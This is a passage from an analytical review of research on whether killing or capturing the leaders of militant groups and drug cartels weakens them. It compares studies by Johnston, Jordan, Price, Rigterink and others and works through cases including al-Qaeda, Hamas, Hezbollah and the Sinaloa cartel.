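To separate the two, Johnston needed comparable years without an attempt, and used propensity-score matching to find them. Johnston estimated how likely an attempt was in each year from the campaign's known characteristics, and sorted the years into four blocks of similar likelihood. Within each block, Johnston then compared years with successful attempts and years with failed attempts to years with no attempt. This analysis uses all 932 campaign-years, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because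 it adjusts only for characteristics that Johnston measured.

Compared with years without an attempt, a successful attempt made the campaign 28 percentage points more likely to end and the government 29 points more likely to win. A failed attempt made each outcome 2 or 3 points less likely, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Most of the gap between successful and failed attempts therefore seems to come from the effect of the successes.

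These results do not rule out harm from failed attempts. The 95 percent interval for a failure's effect on the chance that the war ends that year runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of 3 or 4, and a fall of 9 points would eliminate the usual chance. Johnston also concludes that failures do not increase violence, but these separate estimates cover only whether the war ended and who won. Jordan points out that a failed operation can kill civilians, including relatives of potential recruits, or teach the group to protect itself better. Either could take longer than a year to affect the war.

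### From one success to a policy

A government deciding whether to target leaders cannot choose to have only successes. In Johnston's data, governments removed a leader in 44 percent of the years in which they tried. Combining that with the matching estimates gives the average effect of trying:

0.44 × 28 - 0.56 × 3 ≈ 11 percentage points

That is well under half the effect of a success, and it falls to about 7 points if failures do as much harm as the interval allows. The average effect is smaller still for national leaders. Jones and Olken found some evidence that failed attempts make democratic change slightly less likely, and three-quarters of attempts fail. The modest effect of these failures roughly offsets the larger effect of the few successes, so an attempt makes a country's future less predictable but, on average, doesn't move it far in either direction.

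Even this calculation leaves out how a policy of targeting leaders affects groups before any attack. As Stewart points out, groups prepare for losing their leaders once states start targeting them. They take these precautions whether a later attempt succeeds or fails, so comparing the two outcomes doesn't measure the precautions' effect. A policy could therefore make every insurgency in a country more durable while each individual success still appeared to help. The comparison also misses any benefit from leaders spending their time hiding instead of planning.

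Jordan therefore argues that judging the strategy also requires studying groups that never lost a leader. The groups in Johnston's comparison set may have faced repeated attempts, and some had already lost leaders. Algeria's Armed Islamic Group, for example, appears five times on the list of removals between 1992 and 2002. From a failed attempt on one of its later leaders, researchers could learn how the group fared with that leader alive after several earlier losses, but very little about how it would have developed if the government had never targeted its leaders.

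## Features that help a group survive

Some groups fall apart when they lose a leader, while others replace one leader after another for decades. *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (Jordan 2014) attributes the difference to two features, bureaucratization and communal support. Bureaucratization is how much a group relies on fixed roles, rules and succession procedures rather than on particular people. Communal support is the recruits, money, shelter and information a group gets from the population around it. Age, size and ideology matter in this theory because older and larger groups tend to develop rules, and religious and separatist groups usually have communal support. Jordan's later book treats ideology as a separate factor.

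Price expects nearly all terrorist groups to be fragile, because they are violent, clandestine and based on values. In both accounts, a group is vulnerable if its members follow a person and nobody has prepared a successor, but the accounts differ on how many groups are like that.

### Whether anyone can take over

Members of a group in hiding may get most of their information from its leader, which makes the leader's judgment hard to question or do without. Leaders who fear a coup may also get rid of the people best placed to succeed them. Price cites the extreme case of Abu Nidal, the head of a Palestinian militant group, who ordered the murder of 170 of his followers in a single night because he suspected them of treachery.

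A group may not survive the loss of its leader even if it has a competent deputy. Price borrows a distinction between transactional leaders, who reward followers for their work, and transformational leaders, who change what followers believe and want. After the arrest of Andreas Baader, who led the Red Army Faction in West Germany, a second generation tried to take over. They may have managed the group better than Baader, but they lacked his ideological standing and never had the same control. Aum Shinrikyo lost more than 90 percent of its members during the 1990s, the decade in which police arrested its leader, Asahara.

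Jordan replies that charisma can become routine, an idea from the sociologist Max Weber. Followers transfer their loyalty from the founder to an office, and rules determine who fills it. Terrorist leaders can also be transactional. Some groups offer pay and many offer companionship, and a successor can continue to provide both.

The Islamic State is a good example of loyalty to an office. In June 2006 a US air strike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, from which the Islamic State grew. Whiteside explains in Tankel's roundtable that the movement replaced him with a little-known Iraqi who had been a preacher, had served in Zarqawi's organization and claimed descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe. These became the qualifications for the post. After Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died in 2019, the group announced a new caliph under a pseudonym, and none of its branches abroad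 renounced their allegiance, even though most of them presumably didn't know the real name of the man they had pledged themselves to.

Price's data allow a rough test of how much charisma matters. Founders are presumably more charismatic than their successors, so losing a founder should do more damage. Price found that groups were less likely to end while their founders were in charge, but could not establish that killing or capturing a founder had a different effect from killing or capturing a later leader. The lack of a clear difference fits poorly with a theory that relies heavily on the founder's personal hold over members.

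### Bureaucracy, age and size

Secret organizations rarely publish their rules, so large datasets contain almost no direct measures of bureaucracy. Price recorded whether a group had one leader or several, admitted that this was a weak measure of its structure, and found no significant effect. Jordan uses size and age as proxies. A group with thousands of members needs people to handle money, training and supplies, and a group that has lasted for decades has had time to divide up responsibilities.

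In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Jordan breaks down the 2009 collapse rates by age and size. Groups less than ten years old were the most likely to collapse, and no group older than forty years collapsed after a removal. Groups with fewer than 100 members were also vulnerable, but removal rarely worked against groups with more than 500. Among groups with 500 to 1,000 members, those that had lost a leader collapsed much less often than those that had not.

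These comparisons have the same bias towards long-lived groups as Jordan's overall figures. Age is also hard to interpret because weak groups tend to end early. The groups that reach forty are mostly those that were durable all along, perhaps for reasons unrelated to bureaucracy, so age could predict survival very well without contributing to it.

Price found no significant effect of size, either on how long groups lasted or on how they reacted to losing a leader. The raw counts in Price's article look rather different:

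| Members | Ended by 2008, lost a leader | Ended by 2008, kept their leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100 to 999 | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

Of the smallest groups, 37 lost a leader, and only one of those was still active in 2008, as Jordan would predict. Price's models account for when each group ended and for other traits, and those factors may explain the pattern. For example, if most of the tiny groups were left-wing and faced rich states, their ideology and their opponents' resources could explain their short lives. But only 11 of the tiny groups kept their leaders, so the models had little to compare the other 37 with. Price concludes that small groups are just as durable as large ones, but it would be safer to say that the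 data cannot show whether they differ.

Jordan's wider definition of a leader could also exaggerate the importance of size. A large organization has more senior people, and losing one of fifty should matter less than losing one of three. Large groups could therefore appear little affected by removals even if the death of their top leader would hurt them as much as it would hurt a small group.

Stewart offers another explanation in Tankel's roundtable. Insurgent armies that hold territory need administrators, run schools and clinics, and grow large, while terrorist cells in hiding do little of this. At its peak, the Islamic State governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria, but its cells in Europe had no prospect of governing anyone. Jordan's data include both kinds of organization, so the apparent benefits of size and bureaucracy may partly be benefits of controlling territory. If so, they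 could disappear when a group loses its territory.

### Centralized and decentralized groups

A common view is that decentralized groups have less to fear from losing a leader. Rowlands and Kilberg (2011), in *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership*, tested this by sorting groups into four structures:

- Market groups have no formal leadership. The Earth Liberation Front, a network of radical environmentalists, is their example.
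- All-channel groups, such as the Weather Underground in the United States, have a flat structure in which members are closely connected to one another.
- Hub-and-spoke groups have a clear leadership but depend on local commanders. They put al-Qaeda in this category.
- Bureaucratic groups resemble armies, with ranks and specialized roles, as in the Palestine Liberation Organization.

The main sample covers 249 groups that had each attempted at least ten attacks. Of these groups, 170 ended between 1970 and 2007. Groups with either of the two decentralized structures were less durable in general. Their chance of ending in a given year was nearly five percentage points higher than that of centralized groups, a large gap given that the average for all groups was about 4.5 percent. Age made no difference. Groups with a larger peak membership were slightly more likely to end, the opposite of Jordan's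 result, although peak membership is a poor guide to a group's size in the year it lost its leader.

Losing a leader had no clear effect on whether a group ended, whatever its structure. The one significant result, for the capture of senior figures in all-channel groups, came entirely from a single Colombian paramilitary organization that disbanded in 2006.

Structure mattered more for what groups could do afterwards. When a hub-and-spoke group lost its leader, its attacks fell the next year, in some cases by almost 90 percent. It also carried out fewer attacks on well-defended targets, which take more planning. Rowlands and Kilberg suggest that the leader of such a group coordinates its parts, and that the group has no layer of officials ready to take over. Bureaucratic groups showed no significant change after a leader's capture once the model allowed for their recent level of activity.

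These results come from tests of many combinations of structure, rank, type of removal and delay in a preliminary paper, often with only a few cases in each combination, so some would look significant by chance. Still, they suggest that a group can be very likely to survive the loss of a leader and also very likely to spend the next year or two less able to fight, which a study of group lifespans would miss.

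### Communal support and ideology

A group with popular support can replace the people and money it loses, and it can hide because its neighbors don't inform on it. Jordan argues that support helps especially after a leader is removed, when the group has to recruit and reorganize under pressure. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, built support by running schools, religious institutions and social services. Israel killed two of its top leaders, Ahmed Yassin and Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, in 2004. According to Jordan's article for the Combating Terrorism Center, the killings disrupted Hamas for a time but also increased its support, and it won the Palestinian legislative elections in 2006. Its attacks may have become less deadly, but they became more frequent over the longer period Jordan examined.

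Support is hard to measure across hundreds of groups. Opinion polls exist for Hamas but not for most of the others, so Jordan mainly infers support from the type of group. Jordan reasons that religious and separatist ideas already exist in the surrounding community, and people will go on teaching them whether or not the leader is alive. A Marxist or fascist group more often has a doctrine of its own, which may depend on the person who wrote it. Inferring support from the type of group makes it difficult to separate the effect of support from that of ideology. It also means that a separatist group would be counted as well supported even though such a group can be unpopular with the people it claims to represent.

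The Shining Path does not fit the categories neatly. Its doctrine was Guzmán's own interpretation of Marxism, which should have made the group very vulnerable to his capture. Jordan argues that it withstood the loss because institutions and communal support had already embedded the doctrine. That is possible, but the theory is harder to test if researchers can cite strong institutions after the fact to explain why a prediction based on ideology failed.

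Price expected religious groups to depend especially on their leaders, who interpret doctrine for everyone else, and the results appear to support this. Religious groups were generally 77 percent less likely to end than nationalist groups, but Price writes that they were almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader.

The second half of that finding is probably a misreading of the model. The model includes an interaction term, which measures how much more the loss of a leader changes the risk for a religious group than for a nationalist one. The figure of almost five appears to be that term. To compare a religious group and a nationalist group that have both lost their leaders, it has to be multiplied by the religious group's lower starting risk:

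0.23 × 5 ≈ 1.15

On this reading, religious groups start out much safer than nationalist ones, and losing a leader wipes out the advantage. It does not leave them five times worse off. The raw counts fit this interpretation better:

| Ideology | Ended by 2008, lost a leader | Ended by 2008, kept their leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 17 of 36 (47%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
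| Left-wing | 49 of 55 (89%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |

As Price says, losing a leader is associated with a much larger increase in endings among religious groups than among nationalist ones. But religious groups that lost leaders still ended less often than nationalist groups that lost leaders. The size of the increase for religious groups also depends on just four that ended without losing a leader, and it would have been considerably smaller if two or three more had done so.

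The remaining disagreement with Jordan is narrower. Price and Jordan both find that religious groups are durable in general. Jordan also finds that they are durable after losing a leader, but that result has the same bias towards long-lived groups. Jordan allows a group to count as both religious and separatist, whereas Price puts each group in a single category. Reclassifying a few groups that are both, such as Hamas, could change the results.

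The evidence on left-wing groups is more consistent. They ended more often than religious or nationalist groups in Price's counts, and Jordan's category of ideological groups was the most vulnerable. Rowlands and Kilberg found that left-wing and right-wing groups were both more likely to end than religious ones. Losing leaders may not be the main reason, because many left-wing groups were active in the 1970s and 1980s, and the end of the Cold War took away some of their sponsors and much of their appeal.

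### Allies and rivals

Allied groups can share money, training and information, and a government that has to fight several groups at once has fewer resources to use against each. Price took data on each group's allies from an existing database and found that groups with allies were up to 52 percent less likely to end.

Having rivals also helped, reducing the risk by 39 percent. This is more surprising, since rivals compete for recruits and sometimes kill each other's leaders. Price suggests that rivals also distract the government, and that competition may force a group to learn.

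Both estimates concern a group's chance of ending in general, and Price does not report whether allies reduce the effect of losing a leader. It is also unclear whether having allies and enemies helps a group survive or results from its survival. A group that has lasted twenty years has had more time to make both, and few organizations want to ally with a group that is about to collapse.

### Al-Qaeda after bin Laden

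Shortly after bin Laden's death, Jordan used the theory to predict that al-Qaeda would recover. The group was religious and more than twenty years old, and it probably had more than 500 members. Its leadership was partly bureaucratic, and its affiliates in Yemen and North Africa planned their own operations. Jordan considers this mixture of hierarchy at the top and independence below especially hard to destroy.

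Communal support is the weakest part of the argument. Al-Qaeda did not govern a population or run services as Hamas did. Jordan's article for the Combating Terrorism Center relies on al-Qaeda's appeal to scattered sympathizers and on polls in which substantial minorities of Pakistanis considered its cause legitimate. People who hold that view may still refuse to help the group, for example by hiding a fugitive.

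Price also expected the group's age to limit the damage, but saw signs of trouble. Documents from bin Laden's house showed that he had still been directing operations, al-Qaeda took about a month and a half to name Ayman al-Zawahiri as his successor, and Zawahiri was thought to have little of bin Laden's charisma. Price was right that Zawahiri would be a poor replacement; ten years later, Clarke wrote in Tankel's roundtable that he had struggled to inspire the same allegiance. But al-Qaeda survived, as Jordan had predicted, and Clarke wrote that bin Laden's death had made little difference to affiliates in places like the Sahel.

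Al-Qaeda's ability to attack the West had declined long before bin Laden died. Hudson Institute's *How Al-Qaeda Works* notes that the group lost several key commanders after the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, including planners of foreign operations, and later went years without a successful attack in the West. It kept trying, and came close in 2006 and 2009. The loss of those planners probably contributed to the decline, but al-Qaeda had lost its bases in Afghanistan at the same time, and Western governments had become far more alert.

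### Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran

The wars that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 killed leaders of three organizations that would count as resilient under Jordan's theory. Hamas lost its political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, and its military commander, Mohammed Deif, in July 2024. Within a week of Haniyeh's death, it named Yahya Sinwar to succeed him. Israeli troops killed Sinwar that October, and a committee took over. In May 2025 Israel killed Sinwar's brother Mohammed, who had become Hamas's commander in Gaza.

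Hamas was still organized enough to negotiate the ceasefire of October 2025, return its living hostages and put armed police back on the streets in the part of Gaza that Israeli forces did not hold. This is strong evidence that it could replace leaders quickly in terrible conditions. But it had also lost most of its rockets and thousands of fighters, and could no longer mount anything like the 2023 attack. Two years of bombing and ground combat, which killed tens of thousands of people in Gaza, are enough to explain most of that decline. The deaths of its leaders may have added to it, but there is no way to observe how the same war would have gone if they had lived.

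Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, is a harder test because it lost so many senior people at once. In September 2024 Israel killed much of its military command and then Hassan Nasrallah, its leader for 32 years. Israel killed his expected successor about a week later. An early study by Jordan, which Rowlands and Kilberg cite, had found that groups fell apart every time they lost both their leader and their senior commanders. Hezbollah, however, kept its members of parliament, its social services and many of its fighters, and Nasrallah's deputy became leader at the end of October.

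Even so, Hezbollah's position was much weaker. In November 2024 it accepted a ceasefire in Lebanon while the war in Gaza continued, although Nasrallah had insisted it would fight until that war ended. The next month rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in Syria, which cut Hezbollah's main land route for Iranian weapons. Losing Assad may have done as much lasting damage as losing Nasrallah, and Assad's fall had little to do with who was leading Hezbollah. The group could still fight, and it attacked Israel again in March 2026 after Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed.

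Khamenei died on February 28, 2026, in the opening strikes of a US and Israeli war against Iran. Iran is a state, and its constitution has a procedure for replacing a supreme leader. The president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric govern together until the Assembly of Experts, an elected body of clerics, chooses a successor. The Assembly chose Khamenei's son in early March, while the war continued.

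Iran's quick succession fits the idea that written rules help an organization survive, but it is weak evidence about militant groups. Iran had ministries, courts, tax revenue and a large army, none of which depended on Khamenei being alive. He was also 86, so officials had been thinking about his replacement for years. The strikes that killed him were part of a campaign that also killed commanders and destroyed weapons, and those losses, rather than his death, could explain any later change in Iran's military power.

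## Succession, splintering and loss of control

Hamas named a successor to Haniyeh in less than a week, but groups often face harder problems after naming a new leader. Someone has to fill the new leader's previous job. Rivals may reject the choice and leave with their followers, or members may disagree about whether to keep fighting, as factions of the Shining Path did after Guzmán's capture. Even if everyone accepts the new leader in principle, fighters who obeyed the old leader may not obey the new one.

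### How fast a group can replace its leaders

Gutfraind (2018), in *Understanding Terrorist Organizations with a Dynamic Model*, treats replacement as a question of numbers. The model divides a group into leaders and foot soldiers. Leaders (L) include anyone with much more skill or experience than a new recruit, such as a weapons expert or a financier, as well as the commanders. Everyone else is a foot soldier (F). The group's strength is

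S = mL + F

where m is the number of foot soldiers that one leader is worth. Two equations describe how the group changes over a period such as a year:

change in L = pF - dL - b

change in F = rS - dF - k

The promotion rate, p, is the share of foot soldiers who become leaders each year, and d is the share of members who desert, burn out or leave for other internal reasons. The state removes b leaders and k foot soldiers a year. Recruitment is r times the group's strength, because Gutfraind assumes that stronger groups carry out more successful attacks, which attract recruits. Gutfraind also assumes that a new recruit replaces each foot soldier who becomes a leader.

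Take an invented group with 20 leaders and 400 foot soldiers. One leader is worth ten foot soldiers (m = 10), so the group's strength is 600. Let r and d both be 0.2, and suppose the state removes 6 leaders and 30 foot soldiers a year. If one foot soldier in twenty becomes a leader each year (p = 0.05), the changes in the first year are

leaders: 0.05 × 400 - 0.2 × 20 - 6 = +10

foot soldiers: 0.2 × 600 - 0.2 × 400 - 30 = +10

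If only one in a hundred does (p = 0.01), the group gains 4 new leaders instead of 20, and its leadership shrinks by 6. Repeating the calculation each year gives the following:

| Year | Leaders (p = 0.05) | Foot soldiers (p = 0.05) | Leaders (p = 0.01) | Foot soldiers (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| 1 | 30 | 410 | 14 | 410 |
| 2 | 39 | 440 | 9 | 408 |
| 3 | 47 | 487 | 6 | 397 |
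| 4 | 56 | 551 | 2 | 378 |
| 5 | 66 | 632 | 0 | 352 |

The two groups start out identical and lose the same number of people to the state, but the group that promotes quickly triples its leadership, while the one that promotes slowly runs out of leaders in the fifth year. The state would need to remove only 2 leaders a year to defeat the slower group, but 19 a year to defeat the faster one, nearly as many as that group had at the start.

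If the state removed 18 leaders a year, the fast-promoting group's leadership would shrink to 16 over five years, and its strength would fall for most of that time. An observer would probably conclude the campaign was working. But the number of foot soldiers would be rising throughout, and in the sixth year promotions would begin to outpace losses. Gutfraind proves that in this model a group is certain to collapse once its strength and its number of foot soldiers are both falling, whereas a fall in strength and in the number of leaders does not guarantee collapse.

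The model treats leaders as interchangeable, so removing bin Laden would have the same effect as removing any other leader, and it assumes that foot soldiers become fully effective leaders as soon as they are promoted. In the model, removing a leader weakens the group and so reduces recruitment, but it never angers people into joining. The group also never runs short of money or willing recruits. Gutfraind did not fit the equations to data on any real organization. They are useful mainly for explaining why a state can keep removing a group's leaders for years without making progress, and why the same effort might destroy a different group.

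Al-Qaeda's letters contain evidence that the group lost leaders faster than it could replace them. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (Loidolt, 2022) examines more than 400 of the documents that US forces took from bin Laden's house in 2011. Early in the American drone campaign in Pakistan, the group had little trouble replacing most of the leaders it lost. The branch that planned attacks in the West was the first to run short of replacements. One of its heads described himself as "not competent", and when bin Laden asked in 2009 for someone better, his lieutenant could not find anyone.

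By mid-2010, the shortage had spread to other branches. The same lieutenant reported ten deaths in a single letter without mentioning any replacements. Yet that November he listed 14 potential leaders, most of them from a younger generation. Al-Qaeda still had people to promote, but Loidolt concludes that the strikes were killing experienced members faster than the group could train new ones. It took years of frequent strikes to reach that point, and many of the dead were specialists and middle managers, whose deaths do not count as leadership removal in the narrow sense.

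### Why a weakened group may attack more

A group may also have enough leaders but be unable to make its members obey them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (here the leader) relies on agents (the members) who have different aims and are hard to monitor. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro applied the idea to terrorist groups in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). As Rigterink summarizes his argument, leaders control members by giving instructions and by rewarding or punishing them. Both require contact, which can expose the leader, so a leader under threat must give up some control to be safer.

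Killing the leader should weaken control further. The successor is probably worse at managing members, at least at first, since otherwise he might already have been leader. The killing also gives him a new reason to stay out of sight.

A leader's loss of control increases violence only if members want more violence than the leader does. They may, because leaders have usually been in the group longer and have seen attacks on civilians reduce its public support. Groups also choose fighters for their willingness to use violence, but choose leaders partly for other qualities. A fighter may also gain loot or a promotion from an attack that harms the cause. Rigterink cites a study of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States that found leaders were less inclined to violence than followers.

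Abrahms and Potter, in *Explaining Terrorism* (2015), use the same idea to explain why groups attack civilians at all. Such attacks are puzzling because they tend to make governments less willing to compromise, as Abrahms explains in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015). The proposed answer is that low-level members often make the decisions. Among militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa, Abrahms and Potter found that those without centralized leadership were more prone to attack civilians. They also studied the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism during the uprising of the early 2000s. They argue that pressure on its leaders left low-level members free to attack civilians, as they had wanted to do all along.

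The Pakistani Taliban may be another example. Its leader, Hakimullah Mehsud, was reportedly ready for peace talks when a US drone strike killed him in 2013. The group then split over whether to negotiate, its members argued about whether civilians were legitimate targets, and its attacks increased sharply.

Under the theory, killing a leader removes less restraint when he wants as much violence as his followers, or more. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi built his reputation on indiscriminate killing and ignored al-Qaeda's requests to stop, so his death removed very little restraint. Abrahms supports strikes on leaders of the Islamic State, which grew out of Zarqawi's organization, but doubts the tactic against many other groups (*Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS*, Northeastern University, 2022).

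### Drone strikes that hit or missed

Rigterink tested the theory by comparing US drone strikes in Pakistan that killed a leader with strikes that missed. Press reports often exaggerate the importance of someone who has just died, so Rigterink checked names against an independent Stanford University directory of militant leaders. Of 137 strikes between 2004 and 2015 on people the reports called leaders, only 45 targeted someone in the directory, and 15 of those killed their target.

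The misses seem to have been mostly due to chance. Some leaders had left or not yet arrived, and some survived with wounds. Others were found to be alive after newspapers had reported their deaths. Hits and misses were similar on most of the traits Rigterink measured, including the group involved and how many strikes it had suffered recently. The main difference was timing, since strikes became more accurate over the years.

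To deal with this, Rigterink followed thirteen groups month by month and controlled for lasting differences between groups and for anything that affected all of them in the same month. After a hit, a group carried out more attacks than after a miss. The increase was statistically significant in three of the next six months:

| Months after the strike | Increase in attacks after a hit, compared with a miss |
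|---|---|
| 2 | 47.7% |
| 3 | 70.3% |
| 6 | 52.5% |

Groups averaged about seven attacks a month after a miss, so the largest increase amounts to roughly five extra attacks. Misses had no detectable effect. The effect of a hit had disappeared by about the eighth month, and attacks did not clearly drop afterwards, so there was no sign that groups had merely carried out planned attacks early.

Such an increase could also have causes other than loss of control. A damaged group might switch from difficult attacks to easy ones, or attack more to prove that it was still dangerous. Rigterink found little sign of a switch to easier attacks, since attacks did not become less successful or less deadly overall. There was some support for the second explanation, because attacks on military targets and attacks that the group claimed both increased.

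The evidence for loss of control comes from several other changes:

- Unclaimed attacks increased, which is what one would expect if leaders were disowning attacks they had not ordered.
- Small groups linked to the one that lost its leader were more likely to carry out their first recorded attack three and five months later. Rigterink uses this as a sign of splintering, the break-up of a group into separate factions.
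- Infighting increased in the third month, although there were only forty cases of infighting in the whole dataset.
- The rise in attacks was larger for al-Qaeda and the Afghan Taliban, the two organizations that Rigterink classified as having strong central control.

Attacks on civilians also increased, which Rigterink counts as further evidence. But the civilian category includes almost every attack in the data (an average of 5.06 out of 5.07 a month), so this is nearly the same result as the overall increase. Attacks on private targets, a narrower category, rose in the month of the strike and in two later months. This increase is more informative, but the evidence for it is weaker when all the months are taken together.

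*Leadership Matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) compared successful strikes on leaders with failed ones. It found that after successful strikes, groups shifted their violence from military to civilian targets, both in Afghanistan and Pakistan and in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The explanation with the strongest support was that killing leaders empowers members who have fewer scruples about attacking civilians.

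The two studies agree on the explanation but disagree about attacks on military targets. Rigterink found that these rose too, which looks more like a general increase in violence than a redirection of it. Abrahms and Mierau had to treat all the groups in the Afghanistan-Pakistan area as one, so they could not separate the effect of a strike from other changes over time. Rigterink could better isolate that effect, but Abrahms and Mierau found the same pattern in a second conflict, so it is less likely to be peculiar to Pakistan.

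Rigterink's main result also depends on a debatable choice to count attacks by al-Qaeda's branches around the world as attacks by al-Qaeda, whose leaders were in Pakistan. The branches in Iraq, Yemen and North Africa account for about 97 percent of the combined total. When Rigterink counts only attacks by al-Qaeda's core and its South Asian branch, the increase in attacks disappears.

Rigterink defends the choice by arguing that the leaders in Pakistan tried to control the branches. The increase did occur mainly outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, which would make sense if a new leader had the most trouble controlling distant members. But Loidolt found that by 2010 al-Qaeda's leaders had little or no communication with their affiliate in Iraq, so killing one of them could hardly have loosened their control over it. Wars in Iraq and Yemen, which had their own causes, could plausibly explain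 at least part of the increase instead.

### Studies that found damage or no increase

Hepworth found no sign of retaliation after the United States killed four prominent al-Qaeda figures: Zarqawi in 2006, his successor Abu Ayyub al-Masri in 2010, and bin Laden and the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki in 2011. Al-Qaeda and its allies carried out 152 attacks in the two months before the killings and 153 in the two months after. Average deaths per attack fell from 4.16 to 3.01.

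These totals mostly describe groups that had not lost anyone. The dead men's own groups carried out 14 attacks before the deaths and 18 after, too few to tell a real increase from chance. These attacks may also be badly undercounted, because Hepworth used the database that Whiteside criticized for missing most of al-Qaeda in Iraq's attacks in 2006. Hepworth did not compare the killings with failed attempts. In Rigterink's results, the increase began in the second month and was largest in the third, by which time Hepworth had stopped counting. Hepworth's study is reasonable evidence against a wave of immediate revenge, but it provides little evidence about a slower loss of control.

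Other studies report a decline in the quality of attacks. Wilner (2010), in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, examined the weeks around the killing of four Taliban leaders and concluded that the group became less professional, less successful and lower in morale. According to Hepworth's summary, the Taliban attacked more often after the killings, but used more small-arms assaults and fewer suicide bombings. Whether a government saw progress or failure would therefore have depended on whether it measured the attackers' capability or the number of attacks. Carson (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the “War on Terror”*, found mostly negligible effects on the global jihadist movement as a whole.

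The captured letters show that in 2010 the threat from drones led al-Qaeda's leaders to stop meeting and to write less often, and decisions slowed. The North African affiliate asked in March whether to accept a truce with Mauritania, and bin Laden had still not decided by October. Some members wanted to defect that year, and the head of the Yemeni affiliate objected at length when bin Laden advised restraint.

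Loidolt is nevertheless cautious about blaming the drones for disobedience. Leaders were already struggling with ambitious subordinates in 2008, before they went into deeper hiding, and by 2010 al-Qaeda was also short of money to pay people. The leaders also kept some control. They arranged a large ransom exchange and supervised a plot against oil tankers, and their affiliates still asked for advice. The letters are much stronger evidence that strikes made al-Qaeda slow and short of skilled people than that the strikes made its members more violent.

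Rigterink's finding is also compatible with Johnston's finding that removing an insurgent leader makes a war more likely to end. Johnston looked at whether a war ended within the year, while Rigterink counted attacks each month. They could both be right if removal finishes some groups and makes the others harder to control for half a year. The settings also differ, since the governments Johnston studied were usually fighting with armies on the ground and could exploit a group's confusion, whereas in Rigterink's study the United States was striking from the air at organizations active in several countries.

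The two studies also covered the removal of different people. Johnston counted only top leaders, but just two of the fifteen strikes in Rigterink's study killed someone who had ever led a group. The rest killed senior figures and left the top leader in place, so they are a poor test of what happens when the top leader changes. Johnston and Rigterink disagree more directly about the number of attacks, which fell in Johnston's adjusted estimates. But those estimates varied so much between models that they are a weak basis for rejecting Rigterink's.

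### What happened in Mexico's drug cartels

Drug cartels can usually find new leaders, as Price argued, but the succession may still be violent. From late 2006 the Mexican government prioritized capturing or killing cartel leaders. Gabriela Calderón and colleagues, in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), compared municipalities where leaders were captured or killed with others where violence had previously followed a similar trend.

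Violence increased after the removal of a top leader. Killings linked to the drug trade rose mostly in the first six months, but homicides among the rest of the population stayed higher for longer. Removing a lieutenant made violence worse only in municipalities on important transport routes. Brian Phillips also found that removals generally led to more criminal violence (*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, 2015).

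Leading a cartel is worth a great deal of money, so deputies may fight to replace a leader who is removed, and a rival organization may try to seize a smuggling route while they do. Gunmen who lose their employer can turn to kidnapping or extortion, which would help explain why the effect on the wider population lasted longer. All of this can happen even if neither side wants more violence than the old boss did, because he is no longer there to enforce agreements about who controls what.

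The Sinaloa cartel shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of losing a leader from the effects of how he was lost. In July 2024 US authorities arrested Ismael Zambada, one of the cartel's founders, after a son of Joaquín Guzmán, his former partner, brought him to the United States. By September Zambada's faction was at war with Guzmán's other sons, and the fighting killed more than a thousand people over the following year. Zambada's absence left nobody to settle the dispute, but his followers also had a betrayal to avenge, so an ordinary arrest by the Mexican police might have caused less bloodshed.

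### Al-Qaeda without a declared leader

A group can also fail to announce a successor. Al-Qaeda named Ayman al-Zawahiri as leader about a month and a half after bin Laden's death, but it announced no replacement after a US drone strike killed Zawahiri in July 2022. Bacon and Grimm wrote in *The Jihadist Movement’s Leadership Deficit* (February 2026) that al-Qaeda's core organization had gone three years without a declared leader.

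Sayf al-Adl, a founding member, runs the group informally. The affiliates have not publicly pledged allegiance to him, and his statements attract little attention, even when they concern the war in Gaza. A UN report in July 2025 described growing dissatisfaction with his leadership. He is thought to live in Iran, where the government may restrict what he does. Many of the people he would need to inspire hate that government.

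Secrecy alone does not explain why al-Qaeda has not announced a new leader, since the Islamic State's affiliates have all pledged allegiance to a leader whose identity is still disputed. Al-Qaeda's de facto leader is better known but does not hold the title. This may matter little for day-to-day management, but a pledge gives a leader a claim on affiliates that an informal manager lacks.

Bacon and Grimm think the deaths of earlier leaders only partly explain the jihadist movement's shortage of prominent leaders, because the movement had produced new ones after previous killings. Bin Laden, Zarqawi and the Islamic State's Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi all became prominent through wars that foreign volunteers could join. Gaza has the emotional appeal of those wars but is almost impossible to reach, while the African conflicts are easier to reach but have attracted few people from elsewhere. Social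 media also makes it harder for any one leader to stand out. On this account, removing leaders works better when conditions make it hard for new ones to emerge, and the effect could fade if another war like those began.

Al-Qaeda's affiliates have kept operating without a new leader. UN experts reported in August that militants in Mali had received about $50 million for a hostage they seized in late 2025 (Lewis, 2026, *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says*). The money helped pay for their advances across West Africa and supported al-Qaeda's global network. An affiliate that can raise that much by itself needs little help from a distant leader, although nobody can know whether the network would be more dangerous if it had one.

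## Capturing a leader compared with killing one

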